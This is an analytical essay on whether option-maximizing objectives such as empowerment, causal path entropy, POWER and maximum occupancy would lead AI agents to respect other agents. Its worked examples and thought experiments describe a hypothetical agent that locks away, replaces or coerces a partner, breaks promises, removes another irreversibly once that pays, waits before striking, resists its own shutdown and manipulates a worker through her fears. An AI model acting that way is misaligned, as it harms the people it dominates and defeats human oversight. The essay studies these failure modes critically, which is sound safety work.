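Empowerment and causal path entropy are close relatives. Tiomkin and colleagues put both ideas into a single formula. Let an agent act for T_a steps, wait for ΔT steps, and then watch the world until step T_e. Its generalized empowerment is

C(x₀) = max I(states from step T_a + ΔT to step T_e; actions from step 0 to step T_a − 1 | x₀),

the most information that its actions can carry into the states it watches, if it starts from x₀. Klyubin and colleagues' measure is the version in which the agent acts until the end and looks only at the final state. If T_a = 1 and ΔT = 0, the agent acts once and watches the whole path that follows. This is the "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing that swung the pendulum upright. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* draws the same connection between the two.

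What the kicked version leaves out becomes clear if we split the entropy of a path in two:

H(path) = I(path; action) + H(path | action).

Wissner-Gross and Freer's force pushes towards states where the left-hand side is larger. The kicked version includes only the first term on the right, the agent's influence. The last term covers variation from causes outside the agent's control, such as gusts of wind, rolls of dice and the behaviour of other agents. If only the agent's own action varies, this term is zero and path entropy measures influence. With B in the house, the last term usually isn't zero, and A can then raise the total either by gaining influence or by making its surroundings less predictable.

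Tiomkin and colleagues' method of calculation treats the two sources of variety very differently. They assume that the agent's actions are weak, so that a small push shifts the later state by a proportional amount. Generalized empowerment is then

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ).

For each direction i in which the state can change, ρᵢ is how strongly the system responds to the agent, and σᵢ is the share of the agent's limited effort that it puts into that direction. Dividing the effort optimally between directions gives the maximum. Random disturbances enter only as noise that blurs the result. With this method, a simulated agent swung up a double pendulum and balanced both links upright, although its motor acted only on the joint between them.

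Tiomkin and colleagues leave to future research how several such agents would treat one another, but part of the answer follows from the structure of the measure. If B responds to A in useful ways, such as opening a door when A knocks, B increases A's empowerment. If B's behaviour is random from A's point of view, it is noise, which can't by itself increase a channel's capacity.

### POWER and the goals an agent might have

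Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached the question through goals. They take a Markov decision process, remove its reward, and ask how well an agent could do from a given state if somebody drew the reward at random. Their definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and E is the average over all the reward functions that might be drawn. V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward the best possible policy would collect from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, with a reward t steps away counting γᵗ times as much as one now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without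 limit as γ approached 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the expected reward of a single state is ½, the expected best of two is ⅔ and the expected best of four is ⅘. For a robot that cares only about its next step, the hall has a POWER of ⅘, the kitchen ⅔ and the cellar ½. A very patient robot can go from either the hall or the kitchen to the best of the four rooms and stay there, so the POWER of both approaches ⅘, while the cellar's stays at ½.

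Changing the distribution of rewards can change which state has the highest POWER. If the only reward is in the cellar, the cellar has the highest POWER in the house, even though a robot there can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern what holds for most ways of assigning rewards to states, so they don't depend on one particular distribution.

In an appendix, they describe cases in which empowerment seems to be a poor measure of how much control an agent has. In one of them, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or an even number of steps. For example, a lift might have to return to the ground floor after every trip to one of four upper floors. Starting from the ground, its passenger could be in four places after an odd number of steps, which is 2 bits, but in only one after an even number, which is 0. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values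 however far ahead we look. As the passenger becomes more patient, the POWER of the ground floor approaches 0.65, the average of ½ and ⅘.

Two small buildings can illustrate their other case. In each, a visitor walks through one of two lobbies into one of two rooms. Each lobby in the first building leads to its own room, while both lobbies in the second lead to both rooms. The visitor can reach two lobbies in one step and two rooms in two, so empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon. But only in the second building can the visitor be sure of being able to see both the left lobby and the right room. If each lobby and each room gives an independent random reward once, the best route yields about 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

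Path entropy also distinguishes the buildings, because it counts whole routes: the first has 1 bit and the second has 2. Empowerment would too if the agent's observation covered the whole journey and not just its end. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for that version. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix but still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes.

POWER assumes, oddly, that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some way of choosing a lottery ticket would win the jackpot, so by this formula the buyer has the power to win it. They offer a variant that counts only the policies an agent would actually find.

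Neither empowerment nor POWER gives any weight to B's options for their own sake. A's Markov decision process treats B like any other part of the environment, as part of the rule that determines what happens after each of A's actions. A's possible goals may concern B, but if every state gets an independent random reward, a state in which B is locked up is as likely to be rewarding as one in which B is free. Averaging over many goals makes the measure neutral between those that favor B's freedom and those that favor its confinement, so the measure does not protect B.

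### Where the system ends

Causal path entropy can count B's options directly, and whether it does depends on two details of the 2013 paper. The first is that Wissner-Gross and Freer count the movements of every part of the system, including parts the force doesn't act on. If the system in the tool puzzle had consisted of the large disc alone, freeing the small disc from the tube would have raised the entropy only to the extent that it gave the large disc more varied ways to move.

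The second detail concerns the environment, which is everything outside the system. Wissner-Gross and Freer write a path of the system as x(t) and a path of the environment as x*(t), and they obtain the probability of the system's path by adding up over everything the environment might do:

Pr(x(t)|x(0)) = ∫ Pr(x(t), x*(t)|x(0)) Dx*(t).

The entropy formula measures the variety of a system's own paths, not the variety of its environment. If the wind can blow in a thousand ways but always moves a ball along the same path, the thousand ways add nothing to the entropy. The environment still influences the entropy indirectly, since a wind that scatters the ball makes the ball's path more varied.

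B can therefore enter the calculation either as part of the system, where its own variety adds to the total, or as part of the environment, where it matters only through its effects on A. The equations don't determine which is right. In the simulations, the system was everything visible and the environment was a source of heat. This division is natural for discs in a box, but it isn't an obvious choice when modeling people in a house.

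Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents might act to maximize the diversity of "accessible future paths of their worlds". A world presumably includes the other people in it, so this wording leans towards a wide boundary. In the talk, Wissner-Gross referred only to the agent's own future, which sounds more like a boundary around the agent alone. These are different objectives, and anyone arguing about how freedom-seeking machines would treat people has to specify which one the machines have.

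Salge and colleagues noticed a related difference, that the theory of causal entropic forces does not refer to the "bubble of autonomy" around an agent that thinks and acts. Its formula has a system and an environment, but no separate term for what one agent can choose. They still thought that causal entropic forces might turn out to be a simpler "proto-empowerment" that arises from physics, if researchers could first derive a more general principle about entropy production.

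### Two agents and a doorway

The following example is an original illustration and doesn't come from the literature. A is in a room with one doorway and chooses at random, with equal chances, whether to stay or to go through. B moves at random and blocks the doorway half the time. A has to commit itself before it sees where B is, and if B is in the way, A remains in the room. Now compare this with the same house after somebody has locked B away, which leaves the doorway always clear. Looking one move ahead, the measures give these results:

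| Measure | B free | B locked away |
|---|---|---|
| Path entropy of A and B together | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Path entropy of A alone | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment of A, who observes the full outcome | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| One-step POWER of A | 7/12 | 2/3 |

For the path entropy of both agents together, we need the probability of each outcome. With B free, A gets through while B is out of the way with probability ¼, and A stays in the room while B is out of the way with probability ¼. In the remaining half of cases, B is in the doorway and A is in the room, whatever A decided. The entropy is

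¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

With B locked away, there are two equally likely outcomes, so the entropy is 1 bit.

For the path entropy of A alone, B becomes part of the environment, and we add up over B's positions. A gets through with probability ¼ and remains in the room with probability ¾. The entropy is

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

With B locked away, it is again 1 bit, because A's two possible positions are equally likely.

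Empowerment measures how much A's decision affects what A observes. If B is out of the way, the decision settles which of two outcomes occurs, which gives 1 bit. If B is in the doorway, both decisions lead to the same outcome, which gives 0 bits. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits, and no other way of choosing would convey more information. If B is locked away, A's decision always settles the outcome, so A's empowerment rises to 1 bit.

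For POWER, let A's two possible final positions carry independent random rewards between 0 and 1. A knows the rewards and aims for the larger. If B is out of the way, A gets it, and the expected value is ⅔. If B blocks the doorway, A gets whatever the room pays, which is ½ on average. The result is

½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 7/12.

With B locked away, A always gets the larger reward, so its POWER is ⅔. The figures don't change if the rewards also depend on where B is standing.

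Three of the four counts are higher when B is locked away. Only the path entropy of both agents together gives A a reason to leave B free. When B is free, that entropy is 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 come from A's influence and 1 from B's coin toss. A loses half a bit of influence by leaving B free, but the coin toss adds more than that, so the total rises. Kappen's objection that path entropy is the same everywhere doesn't apply here, because locking B away changes the amount of chance in the system.

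A accepts less influence here and leaves B free, which looks like respect, but the measure would give the same score if B only followed orders. Suppose A tells B where to stand, choosing the doorway with probability one half, and B always obeys. The three outcomes have the same probabilities as before, so the path entropy of the two together is still 1.5 bits.

Empowerment does reflect the change, but not in B's favour. If A can decide both its own move and B's position, it can bring about three distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment would therefore most prefer B to be obedient, then locked up, then free.

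A's empowerment also depends on what it can observe. If A observes only its own position afterwards, its empowerment with B free falls from 0.5 bits to 0.32, because when it finds itself still in the room, it can't tell whether B blocked it or it never tried to leave. If A could look at the doorway before deciding, its empowerment would be 0.5 bits again. This fits a general result, reported by Salge and colleagues, that an agent's average empowerment can't fall when it knows more about the state of the world. Better information about B can therefore reduce the empowerment A loses when B is free, but in this example it never restores the 1 bit A has when B is locked away.

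The count that favours B's freedom also depends on B being hard to predict. Suppose B has many places to go but always keeps out of the way in the same corner. The path entropy of both agents is then 1 bit whether B is free or locked away, because B's behaviour never varies, even though locking B away removes all of B's options. Someone who moves at random would count for more than someone who has many options and knows which one they want.

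Real people are probably seldom so predictable, and those with more options usually behave in more varied ways. Over a long horizon, a free person might do thousands of things that a prisoner couldn't, so unpredictability is a rough stand-in for options when an outsider has no better measure. But an agent that seeks path entropy would still have no reason to prefer people to other sources of variety.

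Suppose A can replace B with a harmless device that moves at random between four positions and never blocks the doorway. The device adds 2 bits to the 1 bit from A's movement, for a total of 3, which is twice the score with B free. A would therefore lock B away and switch on the device. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and if the system included them, the variety of their movements could outweigh anything B did. A modeller can include B in the system and leave out the device and the air, but B's protection then depends on that decision. Another modeller could leave B out and use the same equation.

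## When cooperation gives an agent reason to keep others free

If a modeller leaves B out of the system, A has no direct reason to care what happens to B. But A may need B's help, which can be a reason to treat B well. Wissner-Gross's first argument for kind machines, in the Edge essay, relies on this reason. The argument depends on the condition he gave io9, that agents gain more future possibilities from cooperation than from competition. He cited one of his own simulations as evidence that this can happen.

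### Two discs and a string

The simulation imitates a test that researchers have given to chimpanzees, rooks and elephants, in which two animals must pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the animals with two discs in separate compartments. Each compartment also held a light disc that served as a handle. A string connected the two handles and ran around a horizontal bar that could move up and down. A third disc sat on the bar, out of reach.

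They chose the masses and drag so that a synchronized pull on both ends drew the third disc down with much more force than a pull on one end or two badly timed pulls. They also gave the two large discs unequal starting positions, so that one could lose its end of the string unless they coordinated when to start pushing. A separate causal entropic force acted on each large disc. The large discs first lined up and then pushed their handles down together. This brought the third disc down to the compartments, where both large discs could knock it about.

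According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the two discs cooperate because having a third disc within reach gives them both more possible paths. Neither disc has to model the other's intentions.

The design ruled out most alternatives to cooperation. Because the discs were in separate compartments, neither could push the other aside and take both handles. Pulling alone was a poor substitute for pulling together, although Wissner-Gross and Freer don't claim it could never have worked. Both discs could also use the third disc, since bumping into it didn't use it up. If only one of the two could have kept it, they might have cooperated until it arrived and then fought over it.

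It also matters whose paths each disc's force took into account. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure path diversity over every moving part of a system, yet they call the forcing of the two discs independent. Their main text doesn't explain whether each disc's calculation covered its partner's movements. If it did, each disc's force partly favored more varied paths for the other, so some of the cooperation came directly from the objective. If it didn't, the discs cooperated only because each increased the variety of its own paths, and Wissner-Gross's argument depends on this being the case. The discs might well behave the same way in both cases, because the arrival of the third disc gives each of them more possible paths.

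Even on the more favourable reading, the puzzle shows two agents cooperating to get access to a third disc. If that disc had been an agent that was better off on its bar, the other two would have had the same reason to pull it down, unless their calculations counted its options as well as their own.

### Flocks and pendulums

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated larger groups, flocks in which each agent tries to keep as many different views open as possible. The agents are discs that move on an endless plane and can pass through one another. At each step, an agent can move straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side. It has 40 visual sensors arranged in a circle, each of which registers 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field and 0 otherwise. The agent looks four steps ahead, counts the different patterns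 it could see after each of its five possible moves, and makes the move that leads to the most.

Fifty such agents formed a compact flock and flew in nearly the same direction. Their alignment was about 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the typical figure for flocks of starlings. Charlesworth and Turner had not programmed them to stay together or line up. They suggest that the flock holds together because agents near one another have the most freedom to change their relative positions. An agent far from the others would see much the same thing whichever way it turned.

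The agents also collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a control simulation, partly because an agent counting its imagined futures treats each one as ending at the first collision.

Each agent in the flock assumes that the others will fly straight on at normal speed, and they matter to it only as shapes in its field of view. It would have the same reason to stay with a flock of dummies, although the flock can look considerate because its members seek company and keep out of each other's way. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), which describes a related model, also assumes that the other agents move in straight lines, and acknowledges that the agents don't choose their own moves this way. Charlesworth and Turner also tried more realistic assumptions, such as neighbours that steer to keep the flock aligned, and still got ordered flocks. Those assumptions help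 an agent predict where its neighbours will be, but they don't make it care what those neighbours could do.

The flock also depends on foresight. When the agents looked fewer than four steps ahead, they left the group more and more often. When they started too far apart to foresee the benefits of flocking, they broke up into smaller groups. An agent of this kind has no reason to stay with others if the benefits come later than it can foresee.

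Depending on what they observe, agents can also resist moving as a group. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues simulated 125 agents with a built-in tendency to turn the way their neighbours were heading. This tendency alone aligned the flock and lowered the agents' average empowerment, because each had less and less control over its own direction. When each agent also steered to maximize its empowerment over its own heading, the agents split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher. Charlesworth and Turner's agents, which sought varied views, formed a consensus instead. Hornischer and colleagues' agents, which sought room to move, formed chains and cells because they got in each other's way.

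Richard Mann and Roman Garnett approach groups differently in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*. Imagine several agents in front of two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but nobody knows which is which. Mann and Garnett assign each agent at random to one of the five final options, then average over the two possible arrangements. The probability that A of the N agents go through the first door is

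P(A) = ½ · C(N, A) · (4^A + 4^(N−A)) / 5^N,

where C(N, A) is the number of ways to choose A agents out of N. With eight agents, the chance that they all take the same door is about 17 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent if each tosses a coin. They tend to stay together because they all face the same world, whichever it is.

In the more general version of the model, the number of options behind each door is random. If dead ends are impossible, an agent that arrives after A others have taken the first door and B the second will choose the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). For example, if three have taken the first door and one the second, the next agent will choose the first with probability 2/3. Mann and Garnett note that this matches a rule researchers have observed in insects, fish and people. The rule can also protect a group, because when one member spots a threat and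 avoids it, the others tend to follow.

We can't infer from any of this how an agent that wanted more options would treat others. Mann and Garnett deliberately don't attribute such a desire to individuals, and they see no clear reason why an animal or a person would have it. In their model, entropy represents an observer's uncertainty about what the group will do. The model also leaves out conflicting preferences, and any number of agents can go through the same door without crowding anyone out.

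Shah and colleagues' other experiment comes closest to testing Wissner-Gross's condition, because its two agents can get in each other's way. An elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. At every step, each motor applies the push that gives its pendulum the most empowerment over its own angle, calculated as if the other motor did nothing. Both pendulums can reach the upright position together when their motors are similar in strength. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing up and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon.

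The objective is the same in both cases, so only the difference in strength determines whether the pendulums become partners or one dominates the other. Each partner also generally has less empowerment than a pendulum that dominates a much weaker one. The motors differ in strength between the two cases, so this doesn't prove that one of two equal partners would gain by trying to take over. But it weakens the hope that very capable machines will cooperate with people, who would usually be the weaker party.

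### An agent that lets its pet roam

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues go further and report that their theory, the maximum occupancy principle, can produce "a basic form of altruism". This is the theory behind the agent that swung its pole from side to side. According to the theory, the purpose of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and food and other rewards are only means to that end.

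The agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)].

The sum runs over future time steps t, and γ is the discount rate, as in the definition of POWER. H(A|s_t) is the variety in the agent's choice of action in state s_t. H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen action a_t. α and β weight these two terms.

In the experiment, the agent shares a five-by-five grid with a pet that moves at random. A fence in the middle column can stop the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept α at 1 and raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When β was 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. When β was 1, the fence was open nearly all the time and the pet wandered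 over the whole grid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this altruistic because the agent gives up some of its own freedom to act, by forgoing use of the lever, so that the pet can move.

The agent did this because the researchers had put the pet into its objective. The pet's position is part of the agent's state, and the pet is the only thing in the grid that moves unpredictably once the agent has acted. H(S′|s_t, a_t) is therefore the entropy of the pet's next move, and β sets how much the agent values it. Behind the fence, the pet has at most six possible next positions, or about 2.6 bits. In the middle of the open grid it has nine, or about 3.2 bits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the experiment as a case in which an agent seeks the entropy of others.

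The second term, like the path entropy of A and B together in the doorway example, rewards unpredictability rather than options, so the agent would treat a toy that moved at random the same way as the pet. The experiment shows that an agent will give up some of its own options for another's movement if its designer rewards it for that movement. With β at 0, the agent was rewarded only for the variety of its own actions and had no incentive to preserve the pet's movement.

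### Understanding without caring

Wissner-Gross says machines should have "empathy", which can mean either the ability to work out what another person feels or the tendency to be moved by it. Someone who needs a colleague's help has good reason to develop the ability. A con artist also needs it, and may be better at it than most people.

In another of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, a mouse shares a small grid with a cat that tends to move towards it. The mouse has a home the cat can't enter, but the only food is outside, beyond an obstacle. The mouse always knows where the cat is and takes account of how it moves when planning, but maximizes only the variety of its own future actions. It often teases the cat first, then leads it round the obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. The mouse runs these circuits in both directions about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for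 staying alive ran up to 90 per cent of its circuits clockwise.

The mouse, in effect, understands what drives the cat well enough to get it out of the way. That is fair enough, since the cat would eat the mouse. But the mouse would use the same understanding on a harmless animal that stood between it and the food.

Working with people is harder, because a machine has to infer their feelings. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations and must form beliefs about what they can't see. Progress of this kind could make machines better at working with people. A machine that can tell when somebody is tired or frightened will do less harm by accident, and people will probably be more willing to work with it.

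Understanding people better would also make machines better at manipulation. If a machine knows that a worker is afraid of losing her job, it can reassure her, or it can use the fear to make her work longer. Wissner-Gross's argument holds only if reassuring her leaves the machine with more options. Sometimes it will, since people who discover that they have been manipulated may stop helping. But people are less likely to discover it when the machine understands them well.

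### Partners who can be replaced or forced

Suppose A and B can open a gate only if each pulls one end of a rope. Suppose also that A can reach four futures with the gate closed and ten with it open, and that B, if free, chooses to help half the time. A can then expect seven futures on average, compared with four without B, so A should cooperate under Wissner-Gross's condition.

But A could also tie B to the rope and make B pull every time. If A loses one future by guarding B, it has nine left. Or A could attach a motor to B's end of the rope and have all ten. A would prefer the motor, then force, and only then B's free cooperation. Wissner-Gross compares cooperation with competition, but A has reason to keep B free only if free cooperation also leaves it more futures than forcing B to cooperate or replacing B.

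Cooperation can give A reason to keep B free when B contributes something that A can neither specify in advance nor check. Suppose a swamp lies beyond the gate, and only B can find a safe way across. A can force B to walk, but not to notice things or report them honestly. If A can reach five futures with a captive guide and nine with a willing one, it has a strong reason to keep B willing. By this reasoning, people whose work depends on judgement and private knowledge would be safer than people whose work a machine could measure or do by itself.

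Even then, this gives A reason to protect only the freedoms that B needs as a guide, such as the freedom to explore the swamp and report bad news. A would gain nothing from B's freedom to change jobs, and might lose a guide because of it. The argument also doesn't cover B's neighbours, who don't know about swamps and so can't guide A.

The protection would also shrink as machines improved. A device that could map the swamp would make the guide unnecessary, just as the motor made the person at the rope unnecessary. Wissner-Gross's trading programs, which deal mainly among themselves in less than half a second, didn't have to harm anyone to stop relying on human partners, because better partners were available.

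### Promises

B may foresee this and agree to help only if A promises not to lock B up afterwards. Without help, A has four futures. With help, it has eight if it leaves B free and ten if it then locks B up. A promises, but once the gate is open it will break its word, because ten is more than eight. B expects this and refuses to help, so A is left with four. If A were unable to lock B up, B would help and A would have eight, so having the extra option halves the number of futures open to A.

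The economist Thomas Schelling analysed problems of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He pointed out that a company benefits from the right to be sued, because without it nobody could rely on its contracts. He also imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the promise is worthless unless something enforces it. One solution is for the victim to get free by giving up the option of going to the police, which he can do by handing the kidnapper a secret that could be used to blackmail him.

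An agent that maximizes its options can follow the same reasoning if it looks far enough ahead. It should willingly sign a contract that makes betrayal impossible, because the contract leaves it eight possible futures instead of four. Wissner-Gross recommends that we see intelligence as a process that avoids constraints in its own future. That is too simple, because an agent may need to accept a constraint to get more freedom overall.

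A promise alone won't bind the agent, however. A causal entropic force depends only on the system's present state and the futures that lead from it, and Charlesworth and Turner's agents recompute their model of the future from scratch at every step. A promise made yesterday therefore matters to the agent only if the present state still contains some trace of it, such as a deposit the agent would lose or a witness who will warn others. Reputation can bind the agent if it will have enough dealings, within its time horizon, with people who know what happened.

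These safeguards all depend on someone being able to enforce the agent's promises. A machine that no court can reach can't give B much of a guarantee, even when giving one would serve its objective. A contract also mildly restricts the agent's future options, so once B has helped, the same objective that led the agent to sign gives it a reason to look for a way out.

Cooperation protects B as long as A can't get what B provides more easily by force or from somebody else, or as long as B can hold A to an agreement. A binding contract comes closest to respect because it can keep B free after A no longer needs B. But the contract works by removing A's opportunity to gain from restricting B, whereas respect means passing up a gain that A could take. If enforcement failed, A could increase its futures from eight to ten by locking B up, and nothing in its objective would count against doing so.

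## Whether irreversibility or a stronger intelligence would restrain the agent

Wissner-Gross's other two arguments, if they work, would restrain even an agent that needs nobody's help and that no court can reach. In the Edge essay, he claims that destruction is unintelligent because it is hard to undo, and that a machine that treats humans well can make it more likely that a stronger intelligence will treat it well.

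### Which acts close off the future

The argument from irreversibility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Destructive acts tend to be difficult to reverse.
2. Acts that are difficult to reverse reduce the agent's future freedom of action.
3. An intelligent agent maximizes its future freedom of action, so it avoids destructive acts.

The first premise is mostly true, but A can harm B without destroying anything. A can lock B in a cellar and let B out next week. Releasing B may be harder to undo than locking B up, because B might run away or fight back. An agent that avoids irreversible steps therefore has a reason to keep its prisoners. It also has a reason to stop anyone who might shut it down, because it could not undo its own shutdown.

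The second premise is true if the agent counts every situation it could ever bring about, with no deadline. Before burning a bridge, the agent can reach every situation it could reach afterwards, because it can still burn the bridge. It can also reach situations in which the bridge still stands, and burning the bridge would rule those out. On this count, an irreversible act never adds options and always removes at least one. But that is as true of cracking an egg or teaching a child to read as it is of killing someone, so an agent that strictly avoided losing options would hardly do anything.

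Wissner-Gross and Freer count the paths an agent could follow before a time horizon. Because the horizon is finite, an agent that removes an obstacle today has longer to use the extra room than one that waits. An irreversible act closes some paths, but it may open more for the agent that performs it.

### One irreversible move

Counting A's options in a simple example, original to this report, shows when this happens. Suppose A and B share a house. At each step, A can make one of k ordinary moves or a single irreversible move that removes B for good. Once B is gone, A has m moves at each step.

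Let N(n) be the number of paths open to A when B is still there and n steps are left. Each ordinary move leaves A with N(n−1) paths, and removing B leaves it with m^(n−1). So

N(n) = k · N(n−1) + m^(n−1), with N(0) = 1.

If B has already gone, A has m^n paths. With two ordinary moves (k = 2) and three steps left, the counts are:

| Moves per step once B is gone (m) | Paths if A has kept B | Paths if A has removed B |
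|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 36 | 64 |

If m = 4, for example, A has 3 paths with one step left (2 + 1), 10 with two (2 × 3 + 4), and 36 with three (2 × 10 + 16).

The general rule comes from subtracting one count from the other. If D(n) = m^n − N(n) is the advantage of having removed B, then

D(n) = (m − k − 1) · m^(n−1) + k · D(n−1), with D(0) = 0.

Each further step changes the advantage of removing B by an amount with the same sign as m − k − 1, so removal is better exactly when m is greater than k + 1. A has k + 1 moves while B is there, counting the removal itself, so A must have more than k + 1 moves once B is gone for removal to be better. Looking further ahead changes the size of the advantage but not its direction. With k = 2 and m = 4, the advantage is 1 path at one step, 6 at two and 28 at three.

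The case of m = 2 is less reassuring than it looks. A has far more paths if it keeps B, but only because removing B is an option that A can use only once. A has two ordinary moves whether B is there or not. Of the 20 paths, eight leave B alone to the end, and in the other 12 A removes B at some point. If A lost the power to remove B, the count with B present would fall to eight, the same as with B gone, and A would be indifferent to whether B was there.

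This agent has a reason to wait at every step until the last, when the two choices are equally good. An onlooker who saw B go unharmed for the whole period might conclude that A was peaceful, even though A could still have harmed B.

### Living at another's discretion

B's safety in this house depends on m, which could change. If A discovers two more things it could do in B's absence, m rises from 2 to 4 and A removes B. B can move around until then, but many people would hesitate to call B free.

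The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains the hesitation. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he equates freedom with non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's idea that a choice is free if every option is an open door, including the doors the chooser doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. A doorkeeper who never touches the doors still has what he calls standby control, because people get through only as long as the doorkeeper allows it.

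The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the traditional example, a kindly master who is allowed to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, these slaves would have a good measure of it, which some people find deeply counterintuitive. Pettit sees a modern parallel in employees whose employer can legally fire them at will.

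For Pettit, domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the stronger party to interfere. A robot that would have to break down a door and then deal with the police dominates B less than a robot that faces neither obstacle. Pettit holds that a free person can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them.

We can easily miss domination when we count options. If we calculate B's empowerment assuming that A will keep leaving B alone, B scores as high as someone A could never interfere with. To detect the difference, we would also have to calculate what B could still do if A turned hostile.

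Even respect would not meet Pettit's standard. If A respected B, it would spare B when m is 4 and give up the extra paths. But B would still depend on A continuing to respect it, just as the slaves depend on their master's good will. A contract that makes betrayal impossible comes closer to non-domination because it removes A's power to betray B.

One can doubt that B is any less free if A is certain never to use its power over B. Pettit would reply that B still acts as it wishes only because A lets it. But an agent that maximizes its own options offers no such certainty, because it behaves well only as long as doing so leaves it the most options.

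### What waiting is worth

Economists have a better version of the argument from irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop a natural area if the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. They showed that preservation has an extra value if the decision-maker can expect to learn more later. Economists now call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

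Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be a helper or a nuisance. Removing B leaves A with six futures either way. Keeping B leaves A with nine if B is a helper and one if B is a nuisance, which averages five, so A would remove B if it had to make a final decision today. But if A can wait until tomorrow and find out which B is, it will keep a helper and remove a nuisance, for an average of 7.5 futures, 1.5 more than if it removed B today.

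So Wissner-Gross is right that an intelligent agent has a reason to be careful with things it can't restore, even when its current information suggests it would be better off without them. A hasty or stupid agent would miss this reason.

But irreversibility only gives A a reason to wait. In the example, A still removes B tomorrow half the time, and if waiting would lose A more than 1.5 futures, perhaps because B is using the day to call for help, A should act now. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result also requires the information to arrive with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. If A could discover what life is like without B only by removing B, it would learn nothing by waiting.

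Leaving things as they are can also involve steps that are hard to undo. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets. If A can live safely beside B only by building an expensive wall, it faces an irreversible step either way, and it can't choose between them just by following the general advice to keep options open.

The value of waiting also disappears once there is nothing left to learn. *Message to Any Future AI* advises future machines not to make irreversible changes that they may later regret. This is sensible advice for a young machine that understands little of the world or its own goals, but a machine that has studied people for a long time and thinks it knows what they can offer has less reason to follow it.

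### Kindness as evidence

The third argument doesn't depend on what A thinks of B. Wissner-Gross's phrase is that a machine can "rationally increase the posterior likelihood" of good treatment. A posterior likelihood is a probability that takes new evidence into account, and here the evidence is the machine's own behaviour. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. There may be an intelligence, C, that is as far above A as A is above B.
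2. A doesn't know how C treats those weaker than itself.
3. A and C may make such decisions in similar ways, so if A treats B well, this is evidence that C treats A well.
4. A should choose the act that gives it the best expectations, so it should treat B well.

If kindness to B costs A c futures, and good treatment by C is worth G futures to A, then A should be kind when

[P(C is kind | A is kind) − P(C is kind | A is unkind)] × G > c.

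For example, if A would lose two futures by being kind and gain 20 from C's kindness, A's kindness would have to raise the probability of C's kindness by more than ten percentage points.

Whether this gives A a reason to act depends on a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, and causal decision theory recommends the act that would have the best effects. If C has already made up its mind and isn't watching, nothing A does to B affects C. A causal decision theorist would say that A loses two futures by being kind and gains nothing in return, even if the kindness is a good sign of what C has decided.

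The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that separates the two theories, and a contributor to the discussion *ECL potential objections and FAQ* quotes it. You must take Bet 1 or Bet 2, both of which are bets that the past state of the world causes you to take Bet 2. Bet 2 risks ten dollars to win one, and Bet 1 offers better terms whether the proposition is true or false. Ahmed argues that causal decision theory recommends Bet 1, since you can't change the past. But anyone who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose, because the proposition is then false, whereas anyone who takes Bet 2 wins a dollar. The contributor sees no reason for anyone to take Bet 1. Those who agree should find Wissner-Gross's reasoning at least possible.

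A third family of theories treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may share or predict. These theories could also recommend that A be kind to B, but only if C's choice really depends on A's procedure, and they wouldn't make A care about weaker creatures in general.

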